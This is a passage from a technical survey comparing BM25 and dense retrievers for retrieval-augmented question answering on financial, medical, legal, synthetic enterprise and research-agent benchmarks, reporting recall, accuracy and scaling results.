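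Kobeissi and Langlais (2026), in *Decomposing Retrieval Failures in RAG for Long-Document Financial Question Answering*, split FinanceBench's filings into chunks of 1,024 tokens and tested 150 questions. They report that the retriever often finds the right filing but misses the page or chunk that contains the answer. Short questions also often use different words from the filings. One question asks for the "net AR" of the packaging company Amcor in "FY2020", while the balance sheet has "Trade receivables, net" and "June 30, 2020". The question also includes an instruction to adopt the perspective of a financial analyst, and BM25 raises the score of any chunk that contains those words.

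### Opposite results in one domain

*RARE* (2026) tests retrievers on collections in which many passages are nearly alike. On its finance collection, text-embedding-3-large beat BM25.

| Test | Text searched | Measure | BM25 (%) | Dense (%) | Dense model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T²-RAGBench | excerpts of about 920 tokens | right document in first 5 | 64.4 | 58.7 | text-embedding-3-large |
| RARE, finance | similar passages | required information in first 10 | 59.9 | 67.7 | text-embedding-3-large |
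| FinDER (Choi and colleagues) | paragraphs | evidence covered by first 10 | 11.7 | 26.0 | E5-Mistral 7B |
| FinDER (Wu and Lin) | 160-word windows | marked passage in first 10 | 13.9 | 14.2 | E5-small |

The same OpenAI model lost to BM25 on one financial collection and beat it on another, so neither the subject nor the model alone determines which retriever does better. Where a question's wording comes from appears to matter most. BM25 leads clearly only on T²-RAGBench, where a language model wrote the questions from the page. Near-identical documents also reduce dense retrieval's advantage over BM25. In *RARE*, the OpenAI model led BM25 by 28 points on Wikipedia text but by only 8 on financial text. A weak dense model can eliminate this advantage, as on FinDER.

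Questions within one collection can suit different retrievers. In Wu and Lin's test, BM25 found the evidence for 7.9% of references on financial statements and the dense model for 3.8%, but on shareholder returns the dense model found 22.2% and BM25 13.4%. When Wu and Lin sent each category of question to its better retriever, they found 15.8% overall. They found 18.0% when they gave both retrievers equal weight on every question. Three methods of setting the weight separately for each question did not reliably improve on equal weighting.

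## Medical and legal questions

Medicine and law are out of domain for a retriever trained on web searches. Developers have also trained retrievers on medical and legal material, so tests in these fields can show what such training adds.

### Medical exams and research questions

*Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Xiong, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced MIRAGE, a set of 7,663 multiple-choice questions from five older tests. Three contain exam questions: MMLU-Med (1,089), MedQA-US (1,273) and MedMCQA (4,183). The other two ask about research findings. PubMedQA has 500 yes, no or maybe questions derived from the titles of research papers, and BioASQ has 618 yes-or-no questions. The retriever searched with the question alone, since people with a real medical question don't supply answer options.

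The passages came from four collections: 23.9 million abstracts from PubMed, the US database of biomedical papers; StatPearls, a set of reference articles for clinicians; 18 medical textbooks; and Wikipedia. MedCorp combined all four. Six language models answered each question using 32 passages. Two of the models, MEDITRON and PMC-LLaMA, had extra training on biomedical text. The results in the table use passages from MedCorp, with the lists from four retrievers merged by rank fusion. Each figure is the average accuracy over the three exam sets or the two research sets.

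| Reader | Exams, no retrieval (%) | Exams, with retrieval (%) | Research, no retrieval (%) | Research, with retrieval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 81.1 | 78.9 | 62.0 | 81.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 64.4 | 66.7 | 55.1 | 78.8 |
| Mixtral | 64.8 | 64.1 | 56.4 | 77.6 |
| Llama 2 70B | 49.3 | 47.5 | 51.7 | 62.2 |
| MEDITRON 70B | 54.5 | 55.9 | 60.9 | 66.6 |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B | 47.7 | 47.8 | 59.5 | 60.6 |

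Retrieval helped every model on research questions, but it made GPT-4, Mixtral and Llama 2 worse on exam questions. This is hard to see in the published averages because they weight the benchmark's five question sets equally, although exam questions make up 85% of the benchmark. Averaged that way, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 73.4% to 80.0% with retrieval. If every question counts equally, it rose only from 74.2% to 74.6%, or 32 more correct answers.

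Research questions are easier to support with a passage than exam questions. For PubMedQA, the collection includes the abstract that answers each question, and the merged search ranked it first for 79.6% of them. GPT-3.5 did well on these questions with a single passage and got worse as more were added. Exam questions often describe a patient at length, and the answer may not be in any single passage. GPT-3.5 did worse on them with one to eight passages than with none.

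### BM25 and the biomedical retriever MedCPT

Xiong and colleagues used only one reader, GPT-3.5, to compare individual retrievers. Besides BM25 and Contriever, they tested two specialised dense models: SPECTER, made for scientific papers, and MedCPT, trained on PubMed search logs. The table again shows results with MedCorp.

| Retriever | Exams (%) | PubMedQA (%) | BioASQ (%) | Average of the five sets (%) |
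|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.4 | 36.0 | 74.3 | 60.69 |
| BM25 | 65.4 | 66.2 | 87.7 | 70.05 |
| Contriever | 65.2 | 62.4 | 85.0 | 68.61 |
| SPECTER | 64.7 | 55.8 | 73.1 | 64.63 |
| MedCPT | 66.0 | 66.4 | 85.9 | 70.06 |
| BM25 and MedCPT merged | 65.7 | 67.8 | 88.2 | 70.61 |
| All four merged | 66.7 | 67.4 | 90.3 | 71.57 |

BM25 and MedCPT perform about equally well. Their scores on the separate sets differ by less than two points, which is within the margin of error. In BEIR, the web-trained dense retrievers did worse than BM25 on biomedical questions, so training on PubMed searches seems to close that gap but not to make dense retrieval better than BM25.

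Although SPECTER was trained on scientific papers, it did worse than the general model Contriever. SPECTER's developers trained it to place related papers close together, which is a different task from matching a question to a paper. The kind of text pairs in the training data mattered more here than their subject.

The choice of collection had a larger effect than the choice of retriever. GPT-3.5 averaged 60.7% over the five sets with no passages, and it scored lower with every retriever and merged list when the passages came only from StatPearls, only from the textbooks or only from Wikipedia (18 combinations in all). The losses came mainly from the research questions. With BM25 searching StatPearls, accuracy fell from 74.3% to 60.4% on BioASQ and from 36.0% to 27.6% on PubMedQA, which is worse than guessing at random among the three options. StatPearls covers the same diseases as the research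 papers but seldom reports the finding needed to answer the question, so its passages act as distractors.

A bad retriever could also cancel the benefit of a good collection. With SPECTER searching MedCorp, GPT-3.5 scored slightly lower on BioASQ and MedMCQA than it did without retrieval. MIRAGE required the models to choose an option for every question, so its scores can't show whether better passages would have led them to decline instead of guessing.

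### A controlled comparison from 2026

Bal and Puhan (2026), in *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, held everything except the retrieval method constant. They used 250 BioASQ questions and a collection of 40,181 passages, a tiny fraction of BEIR's version. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small supplied the vectors, and GPT-4o-mini wrote each answer from ten passages. GPT-4o-mini also judged the results on four scales from 0 to 1:

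- **Precision:** how much of the retrieved text is relevant.
- **Recall:** whether the retrieved text contains everything the answer needs.
- **Faithfulness:** whether the passages support the claims in the answer.
- **Relevancy:** how directly the answer addresses the question.

The composite score is the plain average of the four.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Faithfulness | Relevancy | Composite |
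|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.809 | 0.887 | 0.897 | 0.695 | 0.822 |
| BM25 and dense merged | 0.817 | 0.874 | 0.893 | 0.696 | 0.820 |
| Dense, then reranked | 0.852 | 0.852 | 0.902 | 0.701 | 0.827 |
| Dense with three rephrased questions | 0.671 | 0.839 | 0.897 | 0.680 | 0.772 |
| Dense, favouring varied passages | 0.824 | 0.775 | 0.893 | 0.658 | 0.787 |
| No retrieval | 0 | 0 | 0.978 | 0.287 | 0.316 |

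The top three methods are practically equal. The 95% confidence interval for relevancy runs from 0.661 to 0.726 for dense retrieval, from 0.664 to 0.731 for the merged list and from 0.669 to 0.737 for the reranked one. The intervals for precision and recall also overlap, and the composite has no published interval. Adding BM25 with a fixed weight of 0.4 did not help, but Bal and Puhan did not test BM25 alone, so their results can't show which retriever was better.

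The no-retrieval score of 0.316 means very little. Precision and recall are zero because there are no passages to judge. Faithfulness is 0.978 because there are no passages for the answer to contradict, and it accounts for more than three quarters of the composite. Only relevancy can be compared, and retrieval raised it from 0.287 to about 0.70. Even this may overstate the benefit, because the standard prompt tells the model to use only the documents and otherwise to reply that the evidence is insufficient. If the no-retrieval test used the same prompt, some low scores may reflect the model following that instruction rather than lacking the knowledge to answer. None of the four scales measures whether the final answer is correct.

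### Nepali court judgments

Wagle, Adhikari and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Framework for the Nepali Legal Domain Question Answering*, tested BM25 and dense retrieval separately and also checked the answers. Their collection holds 10,265 decisions of Nepal's Supreme Court. Legal scholars wrote 100 questions, each with one correct decision. BM25 ranked that decision first for 91 questions when it searched 500-token chunks and for 88 when it searched whole decisions. The best dense model, multilingual-e5-large, did so for 75.

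OpenAI's o3 then received the whole text of the top-ranked decision. It had to copy out the sentences that supported an answer before writing one, and to decline if it found none. For BM25, the researchers used the whole-decision version because the other version was over ten times slower. The model answered 92 questions with BM25 and 81 with multilingual-e5-large. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 85% of the answers truthful with BM25 and 78% with the dense model. Human judges rated 84% of the BM25 answers truthful.

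Wagle and colleagues do not specify whether these percentages cover all 100 questions or only those that o3 answered. Their scoring prompt gives a refusal zero for truthfulness, which suggests all 100. The choice changes the comparison considerably:

| Percentages cover | Retriever | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all 100 questions | BM25 | 85 | 7 | 8 |
| all 100 questions | Dense | 78 | 3 | 19 |
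| answered questions only | BM25 | 78 | 14 | 8 |
| answered questions only | Dense | 63 | 18 | 19 |

BM25 leads to more correct answers in both cases. If the figures cover all 100 questions, it also leads to more wrong ones, because o3 mostly declined to answer when the dense model missed. With so few questions, a seven-point difference in correct answers could be chance, though the 13-point difference in retrieval probably isn't.

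The test also can't show whether the dense models trailed BM25 because the text was legal or because it was in Nepali. None of them had been trained on Nepali legal text, and their results varied widely. The smaller multilingual-e5-base ranked the right decision first for 38 questions, and LaBSE, another multilingual model, did so for 22. A model that handled Nepali better might have caught up with BM25.

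The questions also help BM25. One states that Dhan Bahadur Gurung was the principal and that the agreement bore the school's stamp, then asks on whose behalf the court found the contract was made. These details all come from the judgment. As with the rewritten questions in T²-RAGBench, the wording suggests someone who has already seen the page.

### Legal questions in other people's words

*A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark* (Zheng, Guha and colleagues, 2025) tested many more questions, all in English. One set has about 3,000 questions from the US bar exam, each describing an invented dispute. The other has 6,853 yes-or-no questions about housing law, adapted from a database that legal researchers compiled by searching each state's statutes. Zheng and colleagues also ran the same two retrievers, BM25 and the dense model E5-large, on two older legal tests, COLIEE and CLERC. In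 those, the query is all or part of a court decision, and the right results are the cases it cites.

Zheng and colleagues measured how much vocabulary a question shares with its correct passage, on a scale from 0 to 1, giving rare words more weight. The average was 0.27 on COLIEE and 0.26 on CLERC, but only 0.07 on the bar exam and 0.09 on housing law. BM25 performed better on COLIEE and CLERC, and E5 performed better on the bar exam and housing law. The table includes two other legal tests, described below.

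| Test | Search text | BM25, recall@10 (%) | Dense, recall@10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COLIEE | a whole court decision | 38.1 | 32.7 |
| CLERC | part of a court decision | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| Bar exam | a short invented dispute | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| Housing law | a question about one state's law | 40.8 | 50.6 |
| LexRAG | a client's side of a consultation | 21.3 | 33.3 |
| CanLegalRAGBench | a description of a legal problem | 19.3 | 45.6 |

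For housing law, the figure is the share of questions with at least one correct statute in the first ten results. Word overlap does not fully explain the differences between the retrievers, since it is as high on Natural Questions as on COLIEE (0.27), yet E5 beat BM25 by 28 points on Natural Questions. Text length may account for some of BM25's lead on the older legal tests, since a COLIEE query averages 6,730 tokens and E5 processes only the first 512.

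*LexRAG* (2025) simulates 1,013 consultations under Chinese law. Each has five questions, and the retriever searches 17,228 statute articles. Follow-up questions use pronouns in place of the legal subject, so BM25 has few words to match. The table gives each retriever's best result across several ways of forming the query.

*CanLegalRAGBench* (Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues, 2026) contains 532 questions that a language model wrote from Canadian court decisions, with instructions not to mention names, dates or other identifying details. One begins "Ex won't leave my house" and asks about penalties for people who keep breaking in. Law students and a paralegal found the relevant cases with ordinary legal search tools. BM25 found less than half as many relevant cases as the best dense system, and merging the two lists gave worse results than dense retrieval alone. Unlike a plain dense retriever,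 the best system drafted an answer, searched again with the draft, and repeated this three times.

A language model can also add the missing legal terms to a query before the search, as on BRIGHT. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 identify the legal issue in a question and list rules that might apply. Adding this text raised BM25's recall on housing law by 10.3 points and E5-large's by 2.2, which brought the two almost level. Recall did not improve for E5-Mistral, a much larger dense model.

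### From statutes to answers

On the housing questions, retrieved statutes raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 23.5 points to 71.7%, which implies about 48% without them, no better than chance. But GPT-4o-mini reached 68.5% when given GPT-3.5's list of possible rules instead of statutes, so most of the gain did not depend on finding the right law.

Accuracy on bar exam questions was harder to improve. GPT-4o-mini struggled to apply even the correct passage. Giving the smaller Llama 3 8B the correct passage raised its accuracy by only about 20%, so Zheng and colleagues calculate that a ten-point improvement in retrieval could raise answer accuracy by at most two points.

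In *LexRAG*, a judge model scored answers from seven language models on a scale of 1 to 10. Four of the models scored lower with the top five articles from a dense retriever than with no articles. Qwen-2.5-72B, for example, fell from 7.24 to 7.09. With the articles that experts had marked as relevant, all seven scored higher than without retrieval.

*Can Small Models Reason About Legal Documents?* (Vaddi, 2026) reports nearly the same accuracy with BM25 as with dense retrieval. Nine models, most of them small, averaged 37.1% with BM25, 36.9% with a small dense retriever and 38.5% without retrieval. Retrieval helped them judge what a contract clause implies but made them worse at identifying the rule that a court decision stands for. The passages came from the tests' own training examples rather than a collection of legal texts, so there may have been little useful text for either retriever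 to find.

### Fixed terms and synonyms

Legal drafters repeat a term so that it keeps the same meaning, while medical writers use several names for one condition. Wagle and colleagues' prompt includes a sample question about how many years it takes to establish adverse possession of land. The article of Nepal's civil code that answers it uses the same phrase for adverse possession, so BM25 would find it easily. If a farmer asks whether a neighbour may keep a field after working it for decades, the question shares almost no words with the article.

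In medicine, a patient may write "heart attack" where a paper has "myocardial infarction", and BM25 does not match the two terms. Abbreviations can instead produce matches with the wrong meaning. Bal and Puhan give the example of "MI", which can mean myocardial infarction or mitral insufficiency, and BM25 scores both meanings the same.

The results don't show the clear BM25 lead in law and clear dense lead in medicine that these differences would predict. BM25 tied with MedCPT on MIRAGE, probably because the benchmark's questions came from examiners and researchers who already use the field's terms. In law, BM25 lost whenever the questions were in everyday language or described a new situation. Zhao and colleagues found that dense retrievers, too, ranked results better for questions phrased by a simulated lawyer than by a simulated layperson.

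BM25 may benefit less than expected from fixed wording that appears in both the question and the documents. *Assessing the Performance Gap Between Lexical and Semantic Models for Information Retrieval* (2025) examined decisions of the Court of Justice of the European Union, which repeat standard formulas. BM25 beat off-the-shelf dense models on four of seven measures. Both did well on the most repetitive passages, and BM25 did better where verbatim repetition was less common and queries were longer. In *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (2026), BM25 beat E5 in both English and French, but all 394 questions came from only two legal documents.

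### Retrievers trained on legal text

The strongest result for a law-trained retriever, Kanon 2 Embedder, comes from Butler and Butler (2026), who work at Isaacus, the company that makes and sells it. For *Legal RAG Bench*, they wrote 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, deliberately avoiding the wording of the 4,876 passages. Answer scores are averages over two reader models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2.

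| Retriever | Right passage found (%) | Correct answers (%) | Answers supported by the passages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kanon 2 Embedder | 86 | 94.0 | 96.0 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 52 | 76.5 | 91.5 |
| Gemini Embedding 001 | 53 | 74.0 | 87.0 |

The 34-point lead over OpenAI's model in retrieval shrank to 17.5 points in correct answers. The reader models often answered correctly from other passages, because a legal handbook states many rules more than once. Butler and Butler did not test BM25, which would have done badly on questions written to avoid sharing words with the passages.

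Kanon 2 had no such lead in the Canadian test, whose developers had no stake in the model. Kanon 2's best set-up found 40.6% of the relevant cases in the first ten results, compared with 45.6% for the newer Gemini Embedding 2 and 43.1% for the small open model EmbeddingGemma. The set-ups differed in more than the embedding model, but a large advantage from legal training should still have been visible.

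Other results are also divided. In *When Rules Learn* (2026), BM25 had higher average recall on Chinese case retrieval than the general model BGE-M3 and two models further trained on legal text. In *LRAGE* (2025), by contrast, legal encoders led to more accurate answers on LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, and fine-tuning them on legal retrieval improved accuracy further.

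## A company's internal documents at growing scale

A company's internal files are out of domain for almost any commercial retriever, because its project names, support tickets and chat threads were never on the public web. The collection also keeps growing, so a system that worked on a trial set of a few thousand files may later have to search half a million. Companies don't publish such collections because they are confidential, so researchers have had to imitate one.

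For *EnterpriseRAG-Bench*, Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues (2026) had language models write the files of an invented company, Redwood Inference, which runs AI models for its customers. More than half of the 511,962 documents are Slack threads and about a quarter are emails. The rest are tickets, wiki pages, meeting transcripts, customer records and code reviews. They deliberately misfiled 8% of the documents and added near-copies in which some facts differ. They also had a language model write 500 questions of ten types. The 175 "basic" questions share a moderate number of words with the right document, while the 125 "semantic" ones avoid its keywords. Other types need several documents or have no answer in the collection.

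### A growing collection with fixed evidence

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *BM25 Wins at Scale*, used this benchmark to measure how collection size affects different search methods. Random samples of different sizes would not work, because a small sample would lack most of the documents that answer the questions. The researchers therefore began with a core of 1,144 documents that stays in the collection at every size. It contains, after removal of five duplicates:

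- the 722 documents that hold the evidence for the questions
- 326 "traps", which resemble the evidence but give wrong information
- 99 "lures" for the 20 questions that have no answer
- two overview pages about the company

For each question, Wang and colleagues collected possible traps by taking BM25's top ten results from the full collection, plus ten that a dense retriever picked from BM25's top 200. A language model kept the candidates that cover the same subject as the right document but report the wrong version, date or decision. For each unanswerable question, the lures are up to five of the most similar documents that the language model confirmed do not answer it.

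The researchers then added the remaining documents in a fixed random order that preserves the mix of sources, increasing the collection's size by about 25% at each step. The largest of the 28 collections has 511,959 documents and 601 million tokens. Each collection contains all the smaller ones, so any change in score comes from the added background documents. The researchers scored BM25 and the dense retriever on nine of the collections.

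Every method used the same language model, Qwen3.6-27B. BM25 and the dense model Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B searched the same chunks of up to 1,200 tokens, and each passed its top five to the language model. The language model was prompted to use only those chunks and to say so if they did not contain enough information. The third method, an agent with no index, listed folders, searched the files for exact strings and opened documents, with a limit of 80 model calls per question.

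A judge model checked whether each answer agreed with the reference answer. An answer that agreed scored the percentage of the reference's separate facts it contained, and any other answer scored 0. For example, an answer with three of four facts would score 75, but adding a contradiction would reduce its score to 0. Declining an answerable question also scored 0, so the scores do not distinguish wrong answers from abstentions.

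### Scores at each size

| Documents | BM25 | Dense | File-searching agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,144 | 74.7 | 58.1 | 77.4 |
| 6,980 | 70.1 | 51.0 | 69.9 |
| 42,587 | 61.2 | 40.7 | 58.9 |
| 131,876 | 55.2 | 36.0 | 50.9 |
| 511,959 | 50.5 | 29.9 | 30.7 |

The agent's lead over BM25 at the smallest size is within the margin of error. The two are level at about 7,000 documents, and the agent is behind at every larger size. The dense retriever trails BM25 at every size, by 16.6 points at the smallest and by 19 to 21 from 7,000 documents up. BM25 therefore overtook the agent because the collection grew, but it already had most of its lead over dense retrieval at the smallest size.

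Wang and colleagues also tested HippoRAG 2, which has a language model extract facts from every chunk and links them in a graph. It scored between BM25 and the dense retriever up to 131,876 documents, the largest collection they tested it on. They estimate that building its graph for the full collection would take 2.9 billion tokens.

### Why the right document drops down the list

Rahmfeld and Sun (2026), in *On The Intrinsic Knowledge Retrieval Scaling Challenge*, explain the decline with one number per question, the probability *p* that a randomly drawn document outranks the right one. In a collection of *N* documents, the expected rank of the right one is

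$$E[\mathrm{rank}]\approx 1+Np$$

If a wrong document has a probability *p* of 1 in 20,000 of outranking the right one, the right document's average rank is 1.25 among 5,000 documents and 26.5 among 510,000. A system that keeps ten results will usually miss it in the larger collection. The right document tends to stay in the first *k* results while *p* is below *k*/*N*, where *N* is the number of documents, so recall depends on that ratio. Two results from 50,000 documents should include the right one about as often as 20 results from 500,000, and the measurements for both BM25 and dense retrieval agree with this. Keeping recall constant while a collection grows 50-fold would mean passing 50 times as much text to the language model, or about 250,000 tokens instead of 5,000.

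Rahmfeld and Sun measured recall@10 on the 300 basic and semantic questions. BM25 fell from 85.0% with 5,000 documents to 55.7% with 510,000, and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small fell from 81.3% to 40.7%. With 5,000 documents, the dense model was about four points behind BM25, whereas the dense model in the scaling study was 17 points behind on an even smaller collection. Near misses may explain part of this difference, because Wang and colleagues filled their small collection with them, while Rahmfeld and Sun filled theirs with a random sample. The two tests also used different models and measures.

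Unrelated documents do little harm. When Rahmfeld and Sun added 100,000 web documents on other subjects to their 5,000 company documents, dense recall dropped by about one point. In practice, new documents can also bring better answers. Ning, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Less LLM, More Documents*, found that larger collections consistently improved answers to general questions, with diminishing returns. The scaling study cannot show this benefit because all the evidence is present from the beginning.

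### Near misses and exact words

Rahmfeld and Sun give the example of a question about the number of computing instances in us-east-1, one of Amazon's cloud regions. Embedding models place us-east-1 and us-west-2 close together because the two codes occur in similar contexts. A document about the wrong region therefore scores almost as high as a document about the right one. The same problem affects dates, version numbers, project codenames and people's names.

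BM25 treats "us-east-1" and "us-west-2" as different words, provided the search software does not split them at the hyphens. Suppose 200 of 500,000 documents contain "us-east-1" and 20,000 contain "instance". Their rarity weights are then 7.8 and 3.2. With the settings used in the earlier examples, an average-length document that contains each word once scores 11.0, while one about us-west-2 that contains "instance" three times scores 1.46 × 3.2 = 4.7.

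This advantage shrinks as the collection grows. In a sample of 5,000 documents, only about two would contain "us-east-1", so the code alone nearly identifies the right one. In the full collection, 199 other documents contain it, and BM25 has to separate the right one from them by the ordinary words in the question.

Exact matching also helps only when the question states the detail that differs between the right and wrong documents. If an employee asks for the current spending limit, the old policy and the new one may match equally well. The search for traps started from BM25's top ten results, so BM25 probably ranks some traps high too. Wang and colleagues do not report how many traps each retriever returned, so their explanation is plausible but not supported by a measurement.

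They checked whether using BM25 to find candidates had distorted the choice of distractors. For 90 questions, they had the dense retriever search the full collection. It returned only 57 of the 431 distractors they had confirmed earlier, along with many new ones. The smaller collections therefore lack many of the documents most likely to mislead the dense retriever, which should have helped it there. At full size the choice of distractors makes no difference, because the collection includes every document.

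### Finding some of the evidence

BM25 often found only part of the evidence. In the smallest collection, the five chunks it retrieved included at least one evidence chunk for 94.7% of the 470 questions with marked evidence, but all of the evidence chunks for only 56.4%. For roughly 180 questions, then, BM25 retrieved only some of the evidence. These would count as successes under a search metric that accepts any hit, although the reader may have lacked sufficient context.

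Some of these gaps are unavoidable with five chunks. The 20 "completeness" questions, such as requests for a full list, need 6.5 documents on average and up to ten. With 42,587 documents in the collection, BM25 scored 27 on these questions and the file-searching agent, which can keep looking, scored 56.

An answer could still earn points when a chunk was missing. BM25's average score of 74.7 is well above 56.4, partly because an answer with only some of the facts earns partial credit, and perhaps also because some of the marked chunks repeat each other.

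### Giving the agent a ranked search

With the full document collection, the agent often failed to find the evidence but used it well when it did. Wang and colleagues tested a fixed sample of 150 questions, 141 of which have marked evidence. The agent found at least one evidence document for 39.0% of those 141, compared with 71.6% for BM25. The agent averaged 85.9 on the questions where it found evidence, and BM25 averaged 73.8 on the questions where it did. Multiplying each system's two figures gives 33.5 points for the agent and 52.8 for BM25, so the agent's better use of evidence did not make up for its poorer search.

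Much of this is due to the agent's search tool, which returned up to 30 matching files in no order of relevance. If a project codename occurs in 12 files, the agent can look at all of them, but if it occurs in 400, the right one may not be among the 30 returned. According to Rahmfeld and Sun, agents in such systems then tend to add words to narrow the search and exclude the right document in the process. In the scaling study, the agent used up its 80 calls on 31% of questions at full size, but its scores also fell on the questions it finished.

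The researchers then replaced the file tools with a BM25 search that returned five ranked chunks, but kept the same language model and call limit. The agent had to search with the user's original question first, and could then reword the query or open documents.

| Method, 150 questions | Score, 1,144 documents | Score, 511,959 documents | Evidence documents found at full size (%) | Tokens per question at full size |
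|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, one search | 81.3 | 54.8 | 65.6 | 5,800 |
| Agent with file tools | 87.1 | 36.9 | 36.8 | 895,000 |
| Agent with BM25 | 90.1 | 69.4 | 72.4 | 101,000 |

The change nearly doubled the agent's score at full size and cut its token use by almost 90%. The sample is somewhat easier than the full set, on which a single BM25 search scores 50.5. The test shows that a ranked search helps, but it can't show that the ranking had to come from BM25, because no agent received a dense retriever.

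A stronger agent does better with plain files. Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 similar file tools and ten minutes per question on the full collection. It found 55.8% of the evidence documents and answered 60.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 68.8% for BM25 with the same reader. Scores also depend on the software that runs the model. On the smallest collection, Wang and colleagues ran Qwen3.6-27B in three agent programs, and it scored 86.3, 82.3 and 43.9.

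*Are File Systems All You Need?* (Rahmfeld, 2026) had earlier compared file search with hybrid search for agents on synthetic company documents and found that file search breaks down at scale. Tests on small collections can miss this, because an agent with plain files may still match or beat BM25 on a few thousand documents. *Follow the Entities* (Jeong, Jauhar and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 and other models on 80 of the benchmark's questions, but over only 2,819 documents. Pages that linked all the documents about a person, project or product improved the agents' results there and on two other benchmarks.

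### Questions with no answer

A language model wrote each of the 20 unanswerable questions by reading a group of related documents and asking about something just outside what they cover. A search therefore returns documents on the right subject that don't contain the answer, so any answer based on them is invented. Wang and colleagues report that the readers that received five chunks declined almost all of these questions, while the file-searching agent sometimes gave an unsupported answer.

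One reason may be that an agent reads more near misses during a long search, and models tend to decline less often when they have more text. The prompts also differed, since the reader was told to say when the context was insufficient and the agent was told only to answer from the documents. In Sun and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4 declined all 20 questions with BM25, with dense retrieval and as a file-searching agent, so agents can abstain reliably on such questions, at least with a stronger model.

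These results are of little use for comparing the two retrievers, because the reader abstained almost perfectly with both. They also come from only 20 questions, and a reader that declined to answer every question would pass. The rate of wrong answers with each retriever on the 470 questions with evidence is more useful, but the combined score doesn't report it separately.

### Stronger embedding models and other checks

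The study's dense model is small, at 0.6 billion parameters, but it clearly beat BM25 on BEIR. Larger models have also lost to BM25 on the company documents. Sun and colleagues tested text-embedding-3-large on the full collection, with ten documents per question and GPT-5.4 as the reader.

| Questions | BM25, evidence found (%) | Dense, evidence found (%) | BM25, correct (%) | Dense, correct (%) |
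|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 500 | 68.4 | 46.0 | 68.8 | 51.4 |
| Basic (175) | 77.7 | 48.6 | 79.4 | 50.3 |
| Semantic (125) | 43.2 | 24.8 | 44.8 | 32.8 |
| Project-related (40) | 65.5 | 49.2 | 60.0 | 52.5 |
| Constrained (30) | 85.0 | 83.3 | 76.7 | 76.7 |

BM25's recall was 18 points higher than dense retrieval's even on the semantic questions, which Sun and colleagues designed to favour dense retrieval. Rahmfeld and Sun point out that some words have no substitute, so a question about us-east-1 has to contain that exact code. The two retrievers had equal recall only on the constrained questions, where several conditions together identify one document.

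text-embedding-3-large dates from 2024, and a newer model might narrow the gap. The labels are unlikely to account for it. Sun and colleagues pooled the results of BM25, the dense retriever and the agent to look for missing evidence, and they discarded questions whose labels needed correcting. That step may still favour BM25 in another way, because it removes questions that several documents answer equally well and leaves more searches for one specific file.

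The synthetic text is a more serious weakness. Sun and colleagues compared their collection with some of the real documents of Onyx, the search-software company behind the benchmark, by measuring the similarity of the documents' vectors, where 1 means identical direction. The average similarity between a document and its ten nearest neighbours was 0.83 in both collections. Between documents from different topic clusters, it was 0.50 in the synthetic collection and 0.36 in the real one, so the synthetic documents are more alike overall and harder to tell apart by meaning. The generated Slack threads also lack the digressions and misunderstandings of real ones. Real employees refer to the same person by full name, handle or job title, and BM25 would miss some of those matches.

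Neither study tested a merged list of BM25 and dense results. *A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation (2026)* tested one on real documents from a scientific facility and shows that its quality depends on the dense model. Over 50 questions, the merged list's nDCG@10 was 72.3 with BGE-M3 and 64.1 with the much smaller MiniLM.

As on T²-RAGBench, a language model wrote most of the company questions from the right documents, although Sun and colleagues told it to avoid long phrases from them. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of wording by paraphrasing about 150 questions. On the paraphrased questions, BM25 scored 63.9 with the smallest collection, the dense retriever 51.8 and the agent 73.3. With 2,254 documents, the scores were 60.1, 49.9 and 67.2. BM25 led dense retrieval by 10 to 12 points, compared with about 16 in the main results, and the agent was further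 ahead of BM25. The comparison is rough because the main results cover all 500 questions. The test did not cover larger collections, so the size at which BM25 overtakes the agent may be larger when people use their own words.

### An independent rerun

Wu, Liang and Li (2026), in *SAG2*, repeated the BM25 test at all nine collection sizes with their own search software and the same reader. Their scores fell from 74.4 to 50.2 as the collection grew, and were within 2.1 points of the original scores at every size. They did not rerun the dense retriever.

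They also tested a system that adds a second stage to BM25. A model judges whether each of BM25's first 100 results supplies a fact needed for the answer. The system then picks rare words from the best passages and searches for those, which can lead to documents that share no words with the question. At full size this system scored 62.5, 12 points more than BM25 alone, and the judging model cost $6.29 per thousand questions.

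Wu and colleagues replaced BM25 with the dense model BGE large for the first search on Musique, a set of Wikipedia questions. Recall@10 rose by almost ten points in the initial list but by only 0.1 points in the final list, because the later searches found most of the passages that BM25 had missed.

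## Research agents that write their own search queries

On the company documents, a language model that could search repeatedly with BM25 did much better than one that received a single set of results. Research agents also search repeatedly, but on harder questions, and often run more than 20 searches before they answer. Most of the queries the retriever receives therefore come from a language model, and their wording can differ from both the user's question and the questions in the retriever's training data.

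### BrowseComp-Plus

OpenAI's BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions that take a lot of research but have short, easily checked answers. Agents usually answer them with live web search, so a score does not show how much the search engine contributed. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) replaced the web with a fixed collection of pages. They gave OpenAI's o3 each question with its answer and asked it for web pages that support every clue. Fourteen students spent more than 400 hours checking these pages and looking for missing ones, and 830 questions remained. For distractors, the team had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler searches and added the pages that Google returned.

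The collection has 100,195 documents averaging 5,179 words each. Each question has about six evidence documents, about three of which contain the final answer.

A question may list several vague clues about a person without naming anyone, which gives a search little to match. With the whole question as the query, BM25 found 1.2% of the evidence documents in its first five results, and the dense model Qwen3-Embedding-8B found 14.5%. In the first 1,000 results, BM25 found 13.7% and the dense model found 76.7%.

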